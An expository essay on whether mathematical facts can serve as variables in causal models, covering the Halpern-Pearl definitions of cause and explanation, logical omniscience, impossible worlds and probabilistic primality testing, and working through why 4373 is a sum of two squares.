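# Mathematical facts as variables in causal models

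## What a causal model is, and why mathematical facts do not fit in one

A causal model describes how the facts of a situation depend on one another. It consists of variables and, for each variable the model explains, an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. One can use the model to work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, and computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers use this to define causes and explanations. The variables usually stand for things that could have been otherwise, such as whether lightning struck a forest, whereas a mathematical fact could not have been otherwise. But people still ask why mathematical facts hold and answer with "because", so several authors have tried to include these facts in causal models.

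The main example in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2025), is the question "Why is 4373 the sum of two squares?" There are two usual answers. One gives the squares: 62² + 23² = 3844 + 529 = 4373. The other uses the theorem that an odd prime is a sum of two squares exactly when it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, which Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640 and Leonhard Euler proved about a century later. Since 4373 is prime and equals 4 × 1093 + 1, it must be a sum of two squares. The easy half of the theorem is that a prime with remainder 3 cannot be such a sum, because an even square leaves remainder 0 on division by 4 and an odd square leaves 1, so two squares together leave 0, 1 or 2. The second answer relies on the hard half, that every prime with remainder 1 is a sum of two squares.

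Halpern considers the second answer arguably better, at least for people who know the theorem. It fits an older account of explanation by the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which an explanation is a law plus particular facts that together imply the explanandum, the fact to be explained. Here the law is Fermat's theorem, and the facts are that 4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1. But Hempel's account does not include causes or what the listener already knows, and it gives no way to rank explanations. Causal models seem able to provide all three.

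### Equations and interventions

Some variables in a causal model get their values from outside the model, and a context is an assignment of values to these variables. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value. If the equations are not circular, a context determines the value of every variable, because one can solve the equations in order, starting with the variables that depend only on the context. A model together with a context is called a setting.

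The standard example is a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. The context is a pair of binary digits, the first setting L and the second setting MD, so there are four contexts. The context stands in for everything the modeller does not model explicitly, such as the humidity and the arsonist's state of mind. The equation for FF has two natural candidates. If the forest is dry enough for either source to start a fire, FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that both are needed, FF = min(L, MD).

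These equations have a direction. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equality sign to an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and MD determine the value of FF, but starting a fire some other way does not force L or MD to be 1. Likewise, a fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading, but pushing the needle up does not raise the pressure.

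An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Ordinarily the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it sets the flame directly. This affects the meat but doesn't move the gas knob, because changing a variable affects only the variables that depend on it. In symbols, [L ← 0] FF = 1 means that the forest would burn if one set L to 0.

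Take the context in which lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops the match. The two forests then respond differently to interventions:

| Intervention | FF if either suffices | FF if the fire needs both |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| L ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MD ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L ← 0 and MD ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What makes something a cause

A but-for cause is a fact without which, according to the model, the effect would not have held. Courts use this test in injury cases. It gives a sensible result in the wet forest, where the fire needs both the lightning and the match, so each is a cause. In the dry forest, either one alone would have started the fire, so neither passes the test, which taken literally implies that the fire had no cause.

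The but-for test also fails when one potential cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock hits first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, although almost everyone wants to call it the cause.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose work made causal models of this kind standard, proposed a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and revised it in 2005. The version now in general use is the modified definition of Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M with context u under three conditions:

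- AC1. Both X = x and φ hold in the setting (M, u).
- AC2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false in (M, u).
- AC3. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both actually happened. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts, so if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing did not. AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test with the option of holding a set of variables W fixed at their actual values. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

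We can see what freezing does by adding two variables to the bottle story, one for whether Suzy's rock hits and one for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. The second variable is actually 0, because the bottle is already in pieces when Billy's rock arrives. If we freeze it at 0 and set Suzy's throw to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same method does not show that Billy's throw is a cause, because we would have to freeze "Suzy's rock hits" at 0, and its actual value is 1.

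In the dry forest with both lightning and match, the cause of the fire is the conjunction of L = 1 and MD = 1, and each conjunct is only part of a cause. If L is set to 0, the match still burns, and freezing MD only holds it at 1, its actual value. The fire still occurs, so L = 1 alone fails AC2. MD = 1 alone fails for the same reason. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire, as the last row of the table shows, so the pair satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither conjunct satisfies AC2 alone.

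This verdict follows only from the modified definition. The two earlier versions allowed a modeller to set MD to 0 contrary to fact while testing L, so under them the lightning and the match were each a cause on their own. Halpern grants that this is arguably a merit of the older versions, but points out that the new one distinguishes the dry forest from the wet one. Much of the difference is verbal, since under a closely related definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every member of the minimal set counts as an "actual cause" and the underlying calculation is the same.

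The choice of variables matters more. Suppose we add to the dry-forest model a variable for "the match alone started the fire", whose actual value is 0, and let the forest burn if lightning strikes or that variable is 1. If we freeze the variable at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. Halpern shows that the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is not even part of one, although the weather and the arsonist did exactly what they did before. Claims about causes are therefore always relative to a model. This is a bigger worry with mathematical facts, because it is less clear what would make one choice of variables and equations the right one. Freezing variables adds no further difficulty there, since Halpern notes that but-for reasoning is enough for the mathematical examples.

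### What an agent knows

Whether a cause explains something depends on what the listener already knows. Halpern borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer and is told that he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. This explains the illness only to someone who did not already know where Johansson worked.

So the theory needs an account of knowledge, and the usual one goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. An agent knows something if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see into her yard. The yard contains a hen that clucks constantly, and if there were a dog, it would never bark. Zoe considers two worlds possible, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a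 hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one world does.

In a theory built on causal models, settings take the place of worlds. An agent's epistemic state is the set of settings the agent considers possible, with a probability for each. An agent can therefore be uncertain about both the equations and the context. For example, a fire investigator may be unsure whether the wood was dry, which affects the equation for FF, and whether lightning struck, which is part of the context. If the arsonist drops the match in every setting the investigator considers possible, she knows that the arsonist dropped it.

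### Where mathematics breaks the scheme

It is easy to write down a model for 4373 with the same structure as the forest fire model. Let P be 1 if 4373 is an odd prime, R be 1 if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, S be 1 if it is a sum of two squares, and D be 1 if it equals 62² + 23², with each variable 0 otherwise. Leaving D aside for now, let the context fix P and R, as it fixed the lightning and the match, and give S an equation consistent with Fermat's theorem. There are again four contexts.

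In the forest example, each of the four contexts describes a way things might have gone. For 4373, only the context in which P and R are both 1 does, because the other three contradict arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, calling it necessary that 2 + 2 = 4 means that no possible world has a different sum. The primality of 4373 is necessary in the same way.

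P = 1 holds in every setting that is consistent with mathematics. If an agent considers only such settings possible, then by Hintikka's definition the agent knows that 4373 is prime. Checking this by hand takes eighteen trial divisions, by the primes from 2 to 61, but under the definition the agent knows it without doing any of them. The same goes for R, S, D and every other theorem. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical truth and every consequence of what it knows.

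A mathematical fact explains nothing to an omniscient agent, who already knows it, just as the asbestos factory explains nothing to someone who already knew about it. This is awkward for Halpern, because mathematical facts then cannot be part of an explanation, yet it is hard to see how anyone could explain a mathematical statement without them.

A more modest picture of the agent would not remove the whole difficulty, because AC2 raises a separate problem. To show that the primality of 4373 is a cause of anything, one has to set P to 0. Formally, one can cross out whatever fixed P, write P = 0, and solve the remaining equations. But the result describes no possible situation, so it is unclear what could make the remaining equations correct. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has picked the variables, the world determines the equations, since one can in principle intervene and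 look. One can stamp out a match and see whether the forest burns, but nobody can make 4373 composite and then check whether it is still a sum of two squares. Composite numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 do not settle the matter either, since 65 is a sum of two squares (64 + 1) and 21 is not.

Replacing the equations with possible worlds makes the problem worse. On the account associated with the philosopher David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the closest worlds where A holds. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) restate the definition of cause so that it works with conditionals of this kind, and they note that such a conditional is vacuously true if A holds in no world. If every world in a structure obeys arithmetic, then 4373 is composite in none of them, so "if 4373 were not prime, the bottle would not have shattered"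 is vacuously true. This satisfies the counterpart of AC2, so the primality of 4373 counts as a cause of the bottle shattering and of everything else that ever happened.

Good modelling practice is another reason not to use these variables. Halpern and Hitchcock require that the values of different variables not be logically related. In their example, a model has one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly". An intervention could then set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which is meaningless because Martha can't say hello loudly without saying hello. D and S are related in the same way. If 4373 equals 62² + 23², then it is a sum of two squares, so an intervention that sets D to 1 and S to 0 is also meaningless.

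There are five main ways to handle this problem. Halpern expands what the agent considers possible to include impossible worlds, which here are settings in which some mathematical falsehood holds. The philosophers Baron, Colyvan and Ripley change the mathematics itself and ask what else would have to change with it. A bolder reply is that mathematical facts are real causes of physical events and of one another. Others say that mathematics constrains what causes can bring about. A favourite example of theirs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* takes from the philosopher Marc Lange, is that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 3 does not divide 23. Finally, in some decision theories an agent intervenes on the output of its own computation, a mathematical fact that the agent does not yet know and settles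 by deciding.

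## How to model an agent who does not know a mathematical truth

Suppose an agent sees a 200-digit number n that is prime. The agent understands what a prime is and can multiply, but has not tested n, and trial division would not help because the candidate divisors run up to about 10¹⁰⁰. By Hintikka's definition, the agent still already knows that n is prime. Describing this agent correctly requires changing either the definition of knowledge or the worlds it refers to.

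### Worlds that only look possible

Hintikka changed the worlds in 1975. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lays out the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent knows something exactly when it is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- People sometimes know a thing without knowing everything that follows from it.
- The logical truths are the sentences that are true in every possible world.
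- Every world an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Mathematicians clearly learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it is hard to deny the second claim on the ground that a valid argument's conclusion is already contained in its premises. Hintikka gave up the fourth claim instead. People who can't follow every consequence of what they know have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Our agent considers one world where n is prime and another where n is composite, so it does not know whether n is prime.

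The easiest way to define a world where a prime number is composite is as a list of sentences, with no restriction on which sentences it contains. The logician Veikko Rantala's 1982 account of impossible worlds is about as permissive, since a sentence and its negation may both be true in the same world. Such lists can represent any kind of ignorance, but they contain only what the modeller put on them. Rantala had earlier invented a more structured kind of world, the urn model, which Hintikka relied on in 1975.

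Urn models treat a sentence such as "for every x there is a y" as describing a game. One player draws an object x from an urn, and the other must answer with a y that makes the rest of the sentence true. The urn's contents may change from one draw to the next, whereas in ordinary logic they stay the same. Jago gives an example with two objects, a and b, in which b is unavailable at the third draw. "Something is b" is true, because b is available at the first draw, but "whatever two objects come out first, one can then draw b" is false. In ordinary logic these two sentences are equivalent.

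We can use the same trick to make 7 composite. "7 is prime" means that for every d from 2 to 6 there are numbers q and r such that 7 = q × d + r, with r greater than 0 and smaller than d. For d = 2 the only solution is q = 3 and r = 1. If the number 1 disappears from the urn after two draws, the equation has no solution for d = 2, so "7 is prime" becomes false. Every particular sum and product stays the same, and someone who can follow only two draws in a row will not notice anything wrong. Hintikka used the number of nested draws to measure how deeply an agent has analysed a sentence.

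The number of draws is a poor measure of difficulty for our purposes. The sentence about 7 and the corresponding sentence about the 200-digit number both need three draws, although a child can settle the first and trial division will never settle the second. Urn models also change only the meanings of "every" and "some". "And" and "not" work as usual, so the agent still knows every truth of propositional logic, however long.

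### Four ways to represent ignorance

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare impossible worlds with three other approaches. They differ in what it takes to know a sentence:

| Approach | The agent knows a sentence when | Why the agent does not know that n is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | it is on a list of known sentences | it is not on the list |
| Awareness | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | it is true in all those worlds, but the agent is not aware of it |
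| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "Yes" to it | the algorithm answers "?" |
| Impossible worlds | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, including impossible ones | n is composite in one of those worlds |

Halpern and Pucella think the choice of approach should depend on the source of the ignorance. Awareness suits an agent who lacks a concept altogether, and algorithmic knowledge suits one whose procedure we can describe, such as an eavesdropper who can read a message only with the right key. Alice, in their example, does not know whether a number n is prime, and she fits neither description. A modeller could give her a single world in which n is prime and say that she is not aware of this, but that would leave out her thought that n might be composite. With algorithmic knowledge, "Alice knows that n is prime" would mean only that some algorithm had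 returned that answer, and she may not be using one. Impossible worlds allow the natural model, in which she considers one world where n is prime and another where it is composite. They also matter to anyone who wants to ask what follows if n is composite, since the other three approaches supply no world in which it is.

If we care only about which sentences an agent knows, the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences and any consistent set of facts, each approach can describe an agent who knows exactly the sentences on the list. In the syntactic approach, the modeller writes the list down. In the algorithmic approach, the algorithm returns "Yes" for just those sentences. In the impossible-worlds approach, the agent considers a single world, in which only those sentences are true. The awareness approach is odder because the agent considers no worlds possible.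 Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent knows exactly the sentences it is aware of, which are the ones on the list.

This equality fails once the agent has to consider at least one world possible. The awareness approach then cannot describe someone who knows both a sentence and its negation, because both cannot be true in the same possible world. The impossible-worlds approach still can, if it allows all the agent's worlds to be impossible.

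An agent's probabilities must be distributed over a nonempty set of worlds. In the awareness approach, these worlds obey ordinary logic, so logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability, even if the agent has not noticed that they are equivalent. If the worlds also obey arithmetic and n is in fact prime, "n is prime" has probability 1, which poorly describes an agent who would bet on it at even odds. With impossible worlds, the probability of a sentence only has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose "n is prime" is true in two worlds, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and its negation is also true in the second. The two sentences then have probabilities 1 and 0.4, which add up to 1.4, even though the probabilities of the worlds add up to 1. A modeller can prevent this by requiring exactly one of the two sentences to be true in each world.

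### Choosing the impossible worlds

Because the modeller has so much freedom, the hard part is deciding which impossible worlds to use, and Halpern and Pucella complain that earlier authors had not done this even for a case as simple as primality. They point out that people describe possibilities by some condition instead of listing them one at a time, and then do not look very closely at each one. So the modeller should start from such a description and apply a simple test to discard whatever is clearly impossible. The test might establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is.

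If an agent cares whether each of k numbers is prime, the description gives 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers. The agent knows that only one of them is possible but cannot compute which. Further computation amounts to a stricter test that rules out more worlds.

Four facts about 4373 can each be true or false: it is prime (P), it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 (R), it is a sum of two squares (S), and it equals 62² + 23² (D). This gives sixteen worlds. Any sensible test excludes the four in which D is true and S is false, because they are contradictory. The last two digits, 73, show that R is true, which leaves six worlds. Fermat's theorem rules out the one in which P and R are true but S is false, leaving five. Someone who then calculates 62² + 23² and finds that D is true has two worlds left, and needs the eighteen trial divisions to determine whether 4373 is prime.

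Each of Halpern and Pucella's worlds consists of ordinary arithmetic plus a separate label for each number, "prime" or "not prime". These worlds are easy to construct, but their labels don't depend on multiplication. In a world where our 200-digit number has the label "not prime", it still has no factors other than 1 and itself. The construction therefore doesn't determine what else would be true if the number were composite, and a modeller who wants an answer has to add it separately.

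### What a primality test tells an agent

Halpern and Pucella's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), has an example in which the modeller adds something of this kind. Alice checks whether a number n is prime, using the randomised test that the computer scientist Michael Rabin published in 1980. The test does a quick calculation on n and a smaller number a, which Alice picks at random. If n is composite, at least half of the possible choices of a are witnesses, meaning that the calculation shows that n is composite. If n is prime, there are no witnesses. Alice takes the answer to "is n prime?" to be "No" if a is a witness and "Yes" otherwise.

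A "No" settles the matter, because only composite numbers have witnesses. A "Yes" does not, because Alice may have picked one of the other numbers. If n is prime, the answer is "Yes" with probability 1. If n is composite, it is "Yes" with some probability q, which is at most 1/2. Halpern and Pucella measure the evidence that an answer gives for a hypothesis by dividing the probability of the answer under that hypothesis by the sum of its probabilities under both. For "Yes" and "n is prime" this is

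1 / (1 + q), which is at least 2/3.

If the test returns "No", the evidence is 0. If Alice runs the test ten times with independent choices and gets "Yes" each time, a value of at most 1/1024 replaces q, and the evidence is at least 1024/1025.

The probability that n is prime depends on how likely n was to be prime beforehand, so it can differ from the evidence of 2/3. Suppose someone chose n at random from all 200-digit numbers, of which roughly 1 in 460 are prime, and that exactly half the choices of a are witnesses whenever n is composite. After one "Yes", the probability that n is prime is about 1 in 230. After ten, it is about 69 per cent, although the evidence is above 0.999. Halpern and Pucella speak of evidence because often nobody chose the number at random, so Alice has no agreed starting probability.

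The value of q is still an open question, because the share of witnesses depends on the particular number and Alice does not know the share for the number in front of her. An ordinary model does not help. Once it includes the fact that Alice is looking at n, she considers possible only the state where n has its true status, and the evidence that n is prime is already 1 before she runs the test.

Halpern and Pucella give Alice one world in which n is prime and many in which it is composite. For each whole number k greater than n/2 and up to n, there is a world in which n is composite and has k witnesses, so the test answers "Yes" with probability 1 − k/n. At most one of these worlds is possible. If the only composite world had three quarters of the choices as witnesses, Alice would know the exact error rate for this number without having worked it out, which would restore some of the omniscience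 the model is supposed to remove. When k varies, the evidence from a "Yes" ranges from just above 2/3 to 1, and Alice can rely only on the lower bound.

These impossible worlds still follow rules. For example, Rabin's guarantee about the number of witnesses holds in every world where the tested number is composite, because Alice knows the theorem and the modeller chose to keep it.

### Why one cannot just exclude the obvious impossibilities

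Alice may consider a world in which a large prime is composite, because she does not know that it is prime, but she should not consider one in which it is raining and not raining. David Lewis made the same distinction in a letter, between subtle and blatant impossibilities, and said that he did not understand how to draw it. *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (Bjerring, 2013) proves that nobody can draw it under fairly standard assumptions.

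Bjerring treats a world as a set of sentences built with "not" and "if … then". A world is maximal if it contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. A world is blatantly impossible if at most one application of a rule of logic produces a sentence together with its negation. An inconsistent world is subtly impossible if producing such a pair takes more than one application.

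The sentences A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C are inconsistent, but it takes two steps to show this, so on their own they are only subtly impossible. A maximal world that contains them is blatantly impossible, because it must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then that and B give C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then A and the longer conditional give "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation.

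The proof shows that this always happens:

1. Take any maximal world that is inconsistent.
2. A set of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions for all sentences A and B. It contains exactly one of A and not-A, and it contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. (To see this, make true just those simple sentences that are in the set. One can then check, from shorter sentences to longer ones, that everything in the set comes out true.)
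3. The inconsistent world must therefore break one of these conditions.
4. If it breaks the condition on negation, then, since it is maximal, it contains both A and not-A. That is a contradiction without any reasoning.
5. If it breaks the condition on conditionals, there are two cases. It may contain "if A then B", A and not-B, and one step gives B. Or it may contain the negation of "if A then B" together with not-A or with B. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so one step gives A and not-B, which again produces a contradiction.
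6. Every inconsistent maximal world is therefore blatantly impossible. Someone who discards the blatantly impossible worlds has only possible worlds left, and the agent is omniscient again.

Bjerring proves this for propositional logic and expects similar results for stronger logics. The trial divisions for 4373 suggest he is right. A maximal world in which 4373 is composite includes a result for each of the eighteen divisions. If one of the results is that the prime divides 4373, doing that one division refutes it. If none is, then in that world 4373 is composite although no prime up to 61 divides it, and one application of the rule behind trial division refutes that.

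Bjerring leaves open the option of avoiding the problem by allowing partial worlds. A partial world leaves out both some sentence and its negation, so it could contain the four sentences above and nothing about "if B then C". A causal model with only the variables P, R, S and D avoids the problem in a similar way, since it has no variables for the individual divisions.

Partial worlds do not help, however, if we also want the agent to believe every trivial consequence of what it believes. Bjerring and Skipper give a short argument for this in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. Any proof, however long, is a series of trivial steps. If a world contains the premises and every trivial consequence of what it contains, then it contains the first line of the proof, therefore the second, and so on to the conclusion. Worlds that obey a weaker logic don't solve the problem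 either, because the agent is then omniscient about that logic.

Any agent who is not omniscient must therefore fail to believe some trivial consequence. In later work, which Bjerring and Skipper discuss, Jago accepts this but holds that it is never determinate which one, and that nobody can rationally assert that the agent has missed any particular one. This view protects the agent from any specific charge of incompetence, but we learn little from it about what the agent can do.

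Bjerring and Skipper's reply seems better. They allow impossible worlds of every kind, including blatantly impossible ones, and describe competence as an ability to move from one state of belief to another. Their logic can express both "the agent believes q" and "the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning". The second is true when q follows within n steps from the contents of each world the agent considers possible. They prove that the steps add up. For example, an agent who can believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two can believe q after four, because the final inference takes one more step. If each trial division counts as one step, an agent who knows the rule behind trial division is nineteen steps from knowing that 4373 is prime. An agent who can manage only five steps at a time is then ignorant of it without being incompetent.

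### Probabilities for unproved claims

An agent who has not finished the calculation may still need to bet on the result. A separate literature addresses what probabilities such an agent should have, and most of it does not use impossible worlds.

The usual argument for giving every logical truth probability 1 is that a bookmaker could otherwise offer the agent bets that together guarantee the agent a loss. Ian Hacking objected in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that this requires the agent to know which sentences are logical truths. He proposed a weaker rule, that people must give probability 1 to what they know. An agent who follows this rule avoids sure losses that it could have recognised from its own knowledge. It may give "n is prime" a probability of 1/2 until it learns more, though the rule does not determine whether 1/2 is sensible.

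The philosopher Daniel Garber wanted to explain how Einstein's theory of gravity could gain support from Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades earlier. Einstein learned in 1915 that the theory implied the orbit. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber therefore treats "A implies B" as a simple sentence with its own probability. The main constraint is that the agent must give zero probability to cases where A and "A implies B" are true but B is false. Garber proved that an agent can satisfy this constraint, obey the ordinary laws of probability, and still be uncertain about such implications. But Garber's agents know every truth of propositional logic, and the proof guarantees only that their uncertainty is coherent.

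Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, guarantees much more. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. The probabilities act like market prices, where a sentence pays out 1 if it is true. The defining property is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this that the probabilities converge and are coherent in the limit. They also prove that if a fast program can list a series of theorems, the algorithm eventually gives each one a probability close to 1 by the day it appears on the list, even if the proofs take far longer to find. These results concern the long run and guarantee nothing about a single 200-digit number on a particular day.

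None of the three gives the effect of an intervention. In each, the natural way to ask about the case where 4373 is composite is to use a conditional probability, such as the probability of S given that P is false. This is the probability that S is true and P is false, divided by the probability that P is false. Once the agent has proved that 4373 is prime, both probabilities are 0 and the ratio is 0/0. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same problem for an agent that knows which action it will take and wants to evaluate the alternatives. They conclude that such an agent needs to reason about logically impossible cases, and list this as an open problem alongside uncertainty about logic.

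Before the proof, the conditional probability is defined, but it does not give the effect of an intervention. Suppose the agent knows Fermat's theorem and knows that 4373 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, but not whether it is prime (P). If the agent learned that 4373 was not a sum of two squares (S = 0), it could conclude that 4373 was composite. But an intervention that sets S to 0 does not make 4373 composite, just as pushing a barometer's needle up does not raise the air pressure. The same probabilities are compatible with either direction of dependence between P and S, so working out the effect of an intervention requires an equation that fixes the direction.

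## Mathematical facts as causes relative to what an agent knows

Halpern supplies such equations and lets the agent be unsure which of them are right. An equation in his models can encode a step of a proof. For example, the step that applies Fermat's theorem becomes an equation that computes the value of S (4373 is a sum of two squares) from the values of P (4373 is an odd prime) and R (4373 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4). A larger model can encode several proofs of the same statement. Halpern lets the epistemic state include settings that contradict arithmetic, but otherwise keeps the theory of explanation that he and Pearl had developed for physical events such as fires and bottles breaking. The question is whether that theory gives sensible results for 4373.

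### When a fact counts as an explanation

The definition of cause takes all the facts as given and picks out those that caused the effect, but someone who asks for an explanation doesn't know all the facts. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) hold that a good answer must tell the person something they don't already know, and that the person must be able to see that it would, if true, be a cause of what is being explained. Halpern later revised their definition of explanation, which was built on this idea, and he applies the revised version to mathematics.

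Let K be the set of settings the agent considers possible, let φ be the explanandum, and let X = x be the candidate explanation, which may be a conjunction of several facts. Then X = x explains φ relative to K under these conditions:

- EX1(a). In every setting in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one conjunct of X = x is a cause of φ, either by itself or together with further facts, which need not belong to the candidate.
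- EX1(b). In every setting in K, an intervention that sets X to x makes φ true.
- EX2. No smaller part of X = x satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- EX3. In at least one setting in K, X = x and φ both hold.
- EX4. In at least one setting in K, φ holds and X = x does not. An explanation that fails only this condition still counts, but as a trivial one.

Halpern considers EX1(b) the key clause. It requires the candidate to be sufficient for φ in every setting the agent considers possible. EX1(a) excludes facts that merely accompany φ. Suppose an agent knows that there was a storm and is unsure only what the barometer showed. Moving the needle to "low" leaves the storm in place in every such setting, so the low reading satisfies EX1(b), but it fails EX1(a) because it is not part of any cause of the storm.

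EX2 removes unnecessary additions, such as the arsonist's sneeze. EX3 excludes candidates that the agent already knows to be false. EX4 concerns what the agent could work out just from being told φ. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) lists the explanations of the forest fire under this definition, including the fire itself, which satisfies every clause except EX4.

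EX4 may seem to conflict with ordinary speech. Someone who does the eighteen trial divisions might say "so that's why 4373 is a sum of two squares", although by then they already know that it is prime. Halpern and Pearl reply to such cases that the fact is an explanation relative to what the person knew before discovering it.

### The forest fire again

Suppose an investigator knows that the forest was dry, so that lightning or a match would have been enough to start a fire, but considers all four contexts possible. Lightning is then an explanation of the fire for this investigator. EX1(b) holds because lightning would start a fire in every context. In the context with both lightning and a match, lightning is only part of a cause, but EX1(a) still holds because it allows the match to be added to the lightning to form a cause. If EX1(a) didn't allow this, lightning could not explain the fire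 as long as the investigator thought that someone might also have dropped a match. The match is an explanation too, by the same reasoning.

In the wet forest, by contrast, a fire needs both the lightning and the match. Each is a cause by itself, but neither is enough for a fire, so only "lightning struck and someone dropped a match" satisfies EX1(b). This explanation is trivial because anyone who knows that the wood was wet and sees the fire can infer both. If the investigator already knows about the lightning, EX2 removes it and the match alone becomes the explanation, which is also trivial.

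The conjunct that is part of a cause may differ from one setting to another. Halpern and Pass describe an agent who knows that Suzy threw her rock and that the bottle broke, but not whether Billy also threw or, if he did, whose rock arrived first. Either throw would have been enough to break the bottle. But neither person's throw is part of a cause if the other's rock arrived first, so only "both threw" satisfies EX1(a) in every setting where it holds.

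Halpern and Pearl's original definition was stricter. It required φ to hold in every setting in K and the candidate to contain a whole cause. McAreavey and Liu show that this definition gives no explanation for the investigator of the dry forest, because one of the contexts the investigator considers possible has no fire. It would also give none for 4373, because the agent described next is not yet sure that 4373 is a sum of two squares.

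### Four settings for 4373

Halpern assumes the agent can see at once that 4373 leaves remainder 1, so R is 1 in every setting. The agent has not checked whether 4373 is prime, so P may be 0 or 1. The agent also knows Fermat's theorem, so if P is 1, S must have the same value as R.

The theorem does not determine what S should be if P is 0, and other composite numbers do not settle it either. Halpern therefore has the agent consider two models, which differ only in this respect:

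- In M₁, a composite 4373 is not a sum of two squares. The equation is S = min(P, R), the same as for the wet forest.
- In M₂, a composite 4373 is a sum of two squares. The equation is S = max(1 − P, R), so S is 0 only if 4373 is prime and has some other remainder.

Two models and two values of P give four settings:

| Setting | P | R | S | Do the values agree with arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
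| M₁, composite | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| M₁, prime | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| M₂, composite | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| M₂, prime | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two prime settings have the same facts and differ only in what would happen if one set P to 0. An agent who finishes the trial divisions therefore rules out the composite settings but still does not know which model is right.

We can now check that "P = 1 and R = 1" explains S = 1:

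- EX1(a). P, R and S are all 1 in the two prime settings. In both, setting R to 0 while P stays at 1 makes S equal to 0, as Fermat's theorem requires. R = 1 is therefore a but-for cause of S = 1, and we don't need any further facts.
- EX1(b). Setting P and R to 1 makes S equal to 1 in all four settings, because the two equations agree when P is 1.
- EX2. Neither conjunct satisfies both parts of EX1 alone, as shown below.
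- EX3. P, R and S are all 1 in either prime setting.
- EX4. In the composite setting of M₂, S is 1 although P is 0. Halpern names the composite setting of M₁ as well, but S is 0 there, so it does not meet the condition.

P = 1 alone satisfies EX1(b), because R is already 1 everywhere, but it fails EX1(a) in the prime setting of M₂, where setting P to 0 leaves S at 1. Adding R = 1 does not help, because R = 1 is a cause by itself there and a cause may not have unnecessary parts.

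R = 1 alone fails EX1(b) because, in the composite setting of M₁, R is already 1 and S is 0. It satisfies EX1(a), but needs the allowance for extra conjuncts in the composite setting of M₂. There, S becomes 0 only if one changes both R and P, so R = 1 is part of a cause together with P = 0.

The conjunct R = 1 is the cause in every setting where the explanation holds, and the conjunct P = 1 makes it sufficient. This division of roles seems to me the best feature of the account, because the agent does not have to decide what would be true if 4373 were composite. The only change EX1(a) relies on is a change of remainder while 4373 stays prime, and Fermat's theorem covers that case.

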